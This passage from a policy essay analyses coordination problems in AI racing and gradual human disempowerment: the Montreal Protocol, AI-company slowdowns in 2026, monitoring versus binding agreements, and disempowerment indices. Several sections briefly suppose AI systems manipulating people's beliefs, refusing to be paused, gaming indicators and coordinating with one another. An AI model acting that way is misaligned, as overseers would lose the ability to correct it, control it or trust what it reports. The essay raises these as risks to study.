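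Other countries had more reason to hesitate, and the treaty changed their incentives. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer ones set up a fund to cover their costs. The small number of companies making most of the world's CFCs also helped. The largest, DuPont, expected it could sell the substitutes.

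Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018, researchers measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

The protocol is encouraging evidence that rivals can cooperate, but it doesn't show that they can do so when holding back is very expensive. A refrigerator still keeps food cold with a different gas, whereas a ministry that gives up AI might have to hire thousands of people and still work more slowly than its counterparts abroad that use it. The two cases would be more alike if someone invented a way to keep people in charge at very little cost, which Greenblatt expects aligned AI to provide.

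### What AI companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 allow a rough test, because people at the leading AI companies said publicly that the race was dangerous. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The companies also asked the government to make the slowdown apply to everyone. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, had dissented two days earlier.

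These executives had something close to the common knowledge that people in many of the scenarios lack. Each knew that the race was risky and that the others had said so in public. If only doubts about one another had kept them from slowing down, as in a stag hunt, the announcements might have been enough to slow them all.

Two months later, people inside the companies were still alarmed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the news outlet Axios and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Sources who talk to a reporter are probably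 more worried than their colleagues, so the article doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

Anthropic then held back, at least a little. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several voluntary measures, including that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. In a passage that appears in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

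The delay seems to contradict the simple prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody ever holds back alone. The strength of this counterexample depends on how much Anthropic gave up. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how far the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His median in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while pretraining waits.

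Greenblatt's model shows how different these two figures are. If a company's lead is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, losing six weeks cuts its chance of being ahead from 50% to about 27%. Losing two or three days cuts it to about 49%. If Lifland's estimate is a fair measure of how much ground Anthropic lost, the delay is good evidence that a company will pay a small price on its own, but says little about whether it would pay a large one. (The delay may have cost Anthropic more than that in sales, since customers will presumably have to wait longer for the new model.)

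A more suspicious commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably expose a false claim this public.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using it for research on making future models more capable. This wait may matter more than the six-week delay because it would apply repeatedly. Lifland estimates that keeping it in place throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

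Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei proposed as a legal requirement would delay it by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that a slower pace might provide an extra year or two.

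The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström, who thinks the driver needs to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

### Do they really think the course is bad?

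Amodei doesn't agree that he should stop, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are partly competitive, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he also expects great benefits from AI and believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without really arguing for it. Still, someone who thinks AI development is worthwhile but too fast is in a different position from someone who thinks it is heading for disaster.

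A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why someone who sees the danger might keep competing. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it wins the race, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. This reasoning is valid, but every company can apply it to itself. If two companies each believe they are the safer one, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. Better information could persuade the less careful company to step aside, so this part of the race might be a mistake rather than a dilemma.

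Companies also compete in ways that encourage caution. Amodei says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It should work best for practices that attract good staff without slowing a company down much. It is harder to get rivals to give up months of progress, because they would lose ground to any company that didn't.

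A government can solve that problem within its own borders. In June 2026, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's as well. American companies evidently can't ignore their government for the sake of competition. Lifland thinks China is the harder problem. He believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

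He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insists on racing, the United States would resume research, but go only as fast as it must to stay ahead. This resembles the conditional promise in Davidson's repeated game, except that one side acts before the other has promised anything. Nobody had tried this by early December, so the events of 2026 don't show whether China would have responded.

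### Building AI and handing over to it

These events are good evidence of visible competition in the race to build AI, but much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, which depends on how the rest of society uses AI once it exists. For example, Anthropic's delay didn't stop customers from replacing their staff with the models already on sale.

People at the AI companies mostly fear losing control of a powerful system or seeing criminals use one. Someone can take both dangers seriously without believing that institutions will neglect people they no longer need. The two subjects briefly came up together in November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their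 free will. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he added that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

Castro distinguishes whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work and make more of their decisions. Amodei clearly answers no to the first question. But according to "Gradual Disempowerment", answering yes to the second often enough could produce the outcome he rejects, even if nobody decides that machines should govern. Competition also makes his principle hard to keep, because a country that turns down efficiency and security for the sake of self-determination may fall behind one that doesn't.

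In some ways, handing work over to AI would be harder to stop than building it. A handful of companies can train the most advanced models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. Millions of employers can use those models without telling anyone. Davidson's argument about a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly fits the builders quite well. Most employers are closer to the firms in the layoff trap, each of which has little reason to hold back because its own restraint would barely change the overall outcome.

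In another way, coordination could be easier here than in a race to build superintelligence. The first company to build superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage, in which case repeated dealing would no longer restrain it. A firm that automates its accounts department a year early gains some money, but its government can still tax it and its rivals can still respond. Until society is locked in, there is more time to punish defectors and change the rules.

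The clearest difference is in what the people involved say. The heads of several AI companies have said they would like everyone to slow down. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note, he also predicted that most companies would "reach the same conclusion" within a year. An executive who privately regretted the layoffs would have had good reasons not to tell investors. But on the face of it, Dorsey was describing a sensible decision that others would soon make too, rather than a race he wished somebody would stop.

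## Which helps more, monitoring or binding agreements?

Suppose a decline stops only if people notice it, which has probability n, and rivals then agree to stop, which has probability c. The chance of stopping it is n times c. If n is 0.9 and c is 0.1, that chance is 0.09. Perfect monitoring would raise it only to 0.10, while doubling c would raise it to 0.18. If the two values are swapped, a guaranteed agreement would raise the chance only to 0.10, while doubling n would raise it to 0.18. If raising either probability by a given amount takes the same effort, raising the smaller one helps more.

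In the race to build AI, c is probably smaller than n. The heads of several leading companies have called the race dangerous, and Anthropic has delayed a model, but no agreement yet holds them all to a common limit. In handing work over to AI, n may be small too, because people can see that labour's share of income has fallen and still disagree about the cause.

Researchers who study climate agreements make a similar distinction. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* lists misjudging the risk of future losses and being unable to punish those who don't contribute as separate obstacles to such agreements.

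The two numbers also affect each other. Suppose better monitoring raises n from 0.9 to 1. If it also gives negotiators a clear limit to agree on, c might rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and the chance of stopping the decline would rise from 0.09 to 0.4. But if it mainly shows each country how close its rival is, c might fall to 0.05, and the chance would fall to 0.05 even though everyone had noticed the decline. There is evidence for both effects.

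### A known danger line makes cooperation easier

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much people need to know before they cooperate. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, everyone lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and each pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

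Half of the groups knew they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that a spinning wheel would choose a number between 100 and 200 after they had bought their chips. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it. Of the 20 that didn't, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose the money. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing it, and all four did.

The prices explain why. Suppose a group needs 150 chips and nine members buy 15 each. The tenth can save €6 by buying none, but will then lose €15 and another €0.75 in payments, so buying 15 is in their own interest. When the threshold is unknown, an expensive chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by at most one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Adding the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets at most 20 cents for €1. The ten members together get up to €2, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma where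 they would all be better off if everyone bought more.

Talking didn't get groups to meet their targets when they didn't know the threshold. With the size of the loss fixed, these groups proposed an average target of 166 chips but bought 77, and four in five of their members bought fewer than they had pledged.

In half of all groups, students also didn't know how large the loss would be, only that it was between €10 and €20. This made no significant difference, presumably because even €10 was more than anyone could save by not buying chips.

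This works only if people know the threshold quite precisely. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and their results fit this calculation. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss. When it was between 145 and 155, 40% of groups did.

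These figures come from a summary by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They point out that real warnings arrive after a period of uncertainty, so they ran an experiment in which the warning came halfway through. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each person started with $40 and would lose 90% of what they had left if the group paid too little into a common account.

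| What the group knew about the amount it needed | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| The same, then a warning halfway that it was between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| The same, then a warning halfway that it was between $108 and $132 | 70% |

With only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. But people who got the precise warning did pay in significantly more than people who got no warning. Even then, only 20% of the groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although that was just $22 per member.

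Monitoring of human influence is far less precise than this. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open question, and nobody has shown that there is a single one. An estimate that lock-in will come when AI does between 30% and 70% of a government's work might alarm the public, which would raise n, but it would probably change c little. It would still be better than no estimate, since according to Hurlstone and colleagues, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

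The experiments also leave out disagreement about whether the outcome is bad. The players all knew that they would lose money by crossing the line, but governments may disagree about whether losing human influence is a loss at all.

### Knowing your rival's position can make a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which better information increases the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

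Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 2, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the risk is one in three. If each knows both, the risk is five in twelve, or about 42%.

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. Cutting corners would let it win slightly more often, but would also make the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous, and in this example the gain is never worth it. A team that knows it is weak has much less to lose, because it would rarely win by being careful. With a capability of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of only 0.25.

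When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead, so the winner of a closer race takes fewer precautions. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it lowers its safety level to 0.2, because the other team could then draw level only by taking no precautions at all.

Sharing information among teams is sometimes safer than having each team know only its own capability. Suppose each team values a rival's success half as much as its own, and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that taking risks matters more than skill. The risk is then 50% if no team knows any team's capability, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if all capabilities are known to everyone.

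The teams in the model all know from the start that the race is dangerous. The harm comes from information about who is ahead, which a disempowerment index could easily include. If the index showed that one country had automated 40% of its government and a rival 38%, citizens of both might be alarmed, but each government would also see how little it would take to get ahead or fall behind. The effect would probably be weaker than in the model, where the winner takes everything, because a country that automates its tax office first doesn't gain a permanent advantage.

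Keeping these figures secret also has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors also need to know what each side is doing. One compromise would be to publish worldwide totals before an agreement and figures for each country afterwards, when a small gap would reassure rivals that nobody was cheating.

### Four groups of remedies

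Kulveit and colleagues divide possible remedies into measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems. They want progress on all four, but stress that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping disempowerment.

Monitoring mainly helps people notice the decline. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create, how many people have close relationships with AI, and how well AI can sway emotions or invent ideologies. Their political measures include AI's role in courts and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand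 it. They also want early warnings of trouble spreading between these areas, for example through AI's involvement in lobbying.

Limits on AI depend much more on c. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", especially without international coordination, but they could still give people time to find something better.

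*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. A government that still gets most of its revenue from workers has a reason to pass such a tax, but it may not have that reason later.

Some ways of strengthening human influence could raise both numbers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster democratic processes, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. David Duvenaud described his work on forecasting in the interview with Rob Wiblin published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He and Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, were training an AI model only on text written before 1930 to see how well it predicted the headlines of 1940. They could then use whatever method worked best to ask a current model about 2035.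 One problem is keeping later text out of the training data, such as a document supposedly from the 1930s that mentions genetic engineering.

Duvenaud thinks the most valuable forecasts would compare what happens if countries coordinate with what happens if they don't. A politician proposing a sacrifice could then cite a prediction from a neutral source that everyone already used. Such forecasts would help people notice the problem and give them something to agree on, provided that rivals trusted the same model.

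The last group, aligning whole systems, would make economies and governments serve people even when those systems no longer needed them. If this worked, monitoring and binding agreements would both matter much less. But Kulveit and colleagues say we lack even a compelling picture of what success would look like, so for now this is a research programme that draws on fields such as ecology and institutional economics.

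### The search for a disempowerment index

Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that some of his co-authors, including Deger Turan, the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, were trying to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. It was meant to turn vague claims about losing control into concrete questions that experts and forecasters could answer. Metaculus now lists indexes on how fast society is adopting AI, how prepared it is for human-level AI by 2030, and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment.

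*The AI Power Disparity Index*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes tracking who has the power to shape AI, which it says no existing index does. A small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy and culture.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture that is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture people create, how much of the choosing and recommending they do, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is compared with human culture. Suppose the scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and each counts equally, so the index is 0.6. If AI takes over all the choosing and recommending, the second score falls to 0. But if AI's output also becomes as diverse as human culture, the last score rises to 1 and the index stays at 0.6, even though people have lost all control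 over what gets recommended.

Governments would also set the weights to suit their own priorities. A government that wanted to look good could give more weight to whatever was going well.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose five people and four AI systems decide by majority vote. The people can win any vote if they vote together. If an AI system replaces one of them, the human share falls only from 56% to 44%, but the AI systems can now win any vote without them. A measure of who can decide would catch this change, which an average could make look minor.

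They also suggest testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A tax office might do this by processing a sample of returns without AI once a year. If the sample takes two weeks one year and three months the next, the office is losing its ability to go back. This test comes closer to measuring lock-in than any count of how much people use AI, and the practice would also help preserve the skills.

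AI use alone is a poor measure of disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would think it was great. The post suggests testing people who oversee AI by sending them decisions they ought to reject. For example, a benefits office might mix 20 obviously wrong decisions into the week's cases. If its staff catch 16 one year and 4 the next, their oversight has become much weaker, even though they still sign every decision. A commenter added that this test could miss other failures, such as officials who spot an error but are afraid to report it because of liability.

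Other indicators are even harder to interpret. Duvenaud once suggested watching the rate of sexually transmitted diseases, since a large fall could mean people had stopped meeting one another. It could also mean doctors had found better treatments, or people had found more fulfilling relationships with AI. He also compared people to a turkey that takes each daily feeding as a sign that the farmer is on its side, until the farmer kills it.

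### How a good indicator goes bad

An accurate indicator can become misleading once someone has a reason to change it. AI makes this worse because it is good at finding ways to improve a score, as in Christiano's example of reported crime.

Suppose a law says that a human must approve every welfare decision. An agency could comply by having one clerk approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, with about 14 seconds for each. The share of decisions with human approval would be 100%, but AI would be making nearly all of them.

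Duvenaud expects people to fight over definitions too. He told Wiblin that if people measured whether humans still received more than 10% of GDP, hybrids of humans and AI might claim to count as human. If they won, the official human share could be large even though most of it went to machines. He added that some of these successors might deserve it, in which case the statistic alone wouldn't show whether anything had gone wrong.

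Developers also can't escape the problem by telling AI to preserve human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores giving AI a measure of people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals and asking it to increase that ability and share it fairly. It says this might be safe and beneficial, but the AI might also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let anyone pause it. In a simpler example from the forum post on measurement, an AI gives you a remote control for the whole universe without telling you what the buttons do. You could technically do anything, but you wouldn't be very powerful.

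Monitoring works better with several indicators, collected by people whose pay doesn't depend on the results. It also helps to test an agency with fake cases without telling it which ones are fake, so that it can't prepare for them. But the tests can't stay secret for ever, because the public and foreign governments have to trust the results. Inspectors could publish their method in advance, choose the cases at random, and reveal them afterwards.

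### What a binding agreement needs

The parties to an agreement first have to define what they are limiting. "Humans must stay in control" is too vague, and the example of the clerk with 14 seconds shows that "a human must approve every decision" isn't good enough either. A more useful rule might set a minimum time for each decision, require staff to catch most planted errors, or reserve certain decisions entirely for people.

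The parties to a binding agreement also have to be able to check compliance. It is easier to check how AI is trained than how an office uses it. Few governments would let foreign inspectors send fake cases to their tax office, let alone to their army.

AI might help make agreements binding. Wiblin described an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the United States and China would both inspect an AI system until they were sure that it would carry out their agreement and had no hidden loyalties. They could then give it enough military power to enforce the agreement on everybody. Duvenaud supported developing such technology, but warned that AI systems will find it easier than people will to use new methods of coordination, and might use them to coordinate with one another. Enforcing an agreement this way would also give the AI much of the influence that the agreement was meant to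 protect, so the countries would need to be extremely sure of the AI's goals.

Penalties matter because it is easy to sign an agreement and then break it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, most of the students who didn't know the threshold broke their pledges. The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating, as with the fines in the two-firm example.

Finally, enough countries have to take part. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out of a treaty, and each member's trade restrictions cost it 2. It would stay out if there were four members, because the restrictions would cost it only 8, but join if there were six, because they would cost it 12. The treaty could therefore be written to take effect only once six countries had signed, so that no country had to go first. Barrett and Dannenberg credit trade restrictions for part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, and recommend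 them because they work even if nobody knows where the danger line is.

They also recommend technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them, which is how the MARPOL treaty reduced oil pollution from tankers. For AI, major economies might accept contracts only if a named person had approved them and others could check that approval. A company that wanted to trade with them would then need people to approve its contracts, whatever its own government required.

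At the end of November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

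The G20 is a sensible place to seek enough participants because it includes both the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks would improve monitoring and could later help with verification. But the compact's four subjects don't include penalties, and the G20 has no power to punish its members. The compact's effect also depends on how negotiators define human oversight. As proposed, it would probably do more to help people notice a decline than to stop them from competing.

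### Limits that take effect automatically

Countries could combine the two approaches by agreeing now on limits that take effect only if an indicator crosses a set level. For example, if staff in most large ministries failed the test with planted errors two years in a row, every country in the agreement would have to return certain decisions to people.

An agreement to limit AI only if a reliable indicator shows that the decline is real could help countries that disagree about how serious the problem is. Suppose each country would lose 10 units of welfare by limiting AI, but would avoid a loss of 40 if the decline is real. One country thinks there is a 90% chance that it is real, and another thinks there is a 10% chance. The sceptical country would refuse to adopt limits today, because it would lose 10 for an expected benefit of 4. Under the conditional agreement, each country would adopt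 limits only if the decline is real, for a net gain of 30. The expected gain is therefore 3 for the sceptical country and 27 for the worried one, so both have a reason to sign.

The sceptical country no longer has a reason to sign if the indicator gives too many false alarms. In this example, it would refuse if the limits took effect in more than a third of the cases where nothing was wrong.

The limits also have to take effect early enough. Suppose an indicator starts at 100 and falls by 4 points a year, and experts expect lock-in somewhere between 60 and 40. If the statistics come out a year late and it takes three years to train people to take over again, the limits have to take effect at 76 to be safe. People may still be happy with AI at that point, so governments would be under pressure to postpone the limits, and the agreement would have to make that difficult.

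Some experimental evidence supports setting an earlier target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a study by Milinski and colleagues in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game modestly increased their chance of reaching the final one. In that game, though, everyone knew where both thresholds were. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted scientists to identify the danger line because countries wouldn't have believed in one chosen by politicians. A level such as 76 is partly a political choice. Crossing it does no immediate harm, so countries would respect it only if the agreement punished those that crossed it.

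Countries would also have to choose the statistic carefully. If they had agreed to act when labour's share of American income fell below 50%, the Commerce Department's figure for the third quarter of 2026 would have triggered the limits, but the Labor Department's latest figure would not have. A government close to the agreed level would have good reason to prefer the figure that suited it. It might be better to require two out of three measures to fall below the agreed level, with an outside body collecting at least one of them.

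Automatic limits would not help if people had come to approve of the change. They could see the indicator fall, understand what it meant, and vote to leave the treaty. Earlier generations can at most make the change reversible, so that people who later regret it can go back.

The table matches each result of the two tests to the measures that would help.

| Would the truth alone stop the decline? | Would an enforceable agreement alone stop it? | Situation | What helps |
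|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | People are mistaken about what they gain or lose | Monitoring, with results that people can understand and trust |
| No | Yes | People understand the loss, but whoever holds back alone falls behind | A binding agreement, with monitoring mainly to catch cheating |
| Yes, if everyone learns it publicly | Yes | People would hold back if they trusted others to do the same | A public announcement or an agreement, whichever is quicker |
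| No | No, but both together would | People underestimate the loss and would keep competing even if they didn't | Monitoring first, then a binding agreement, or limits that take effect automatically |
| No | No | The change is already locked in | Nothing afterwards; beforehand, keeping people trained and testing whether they can take over |
| No | No | People understand the change and approve of it | Public debate about values, and keeping the change reversible |
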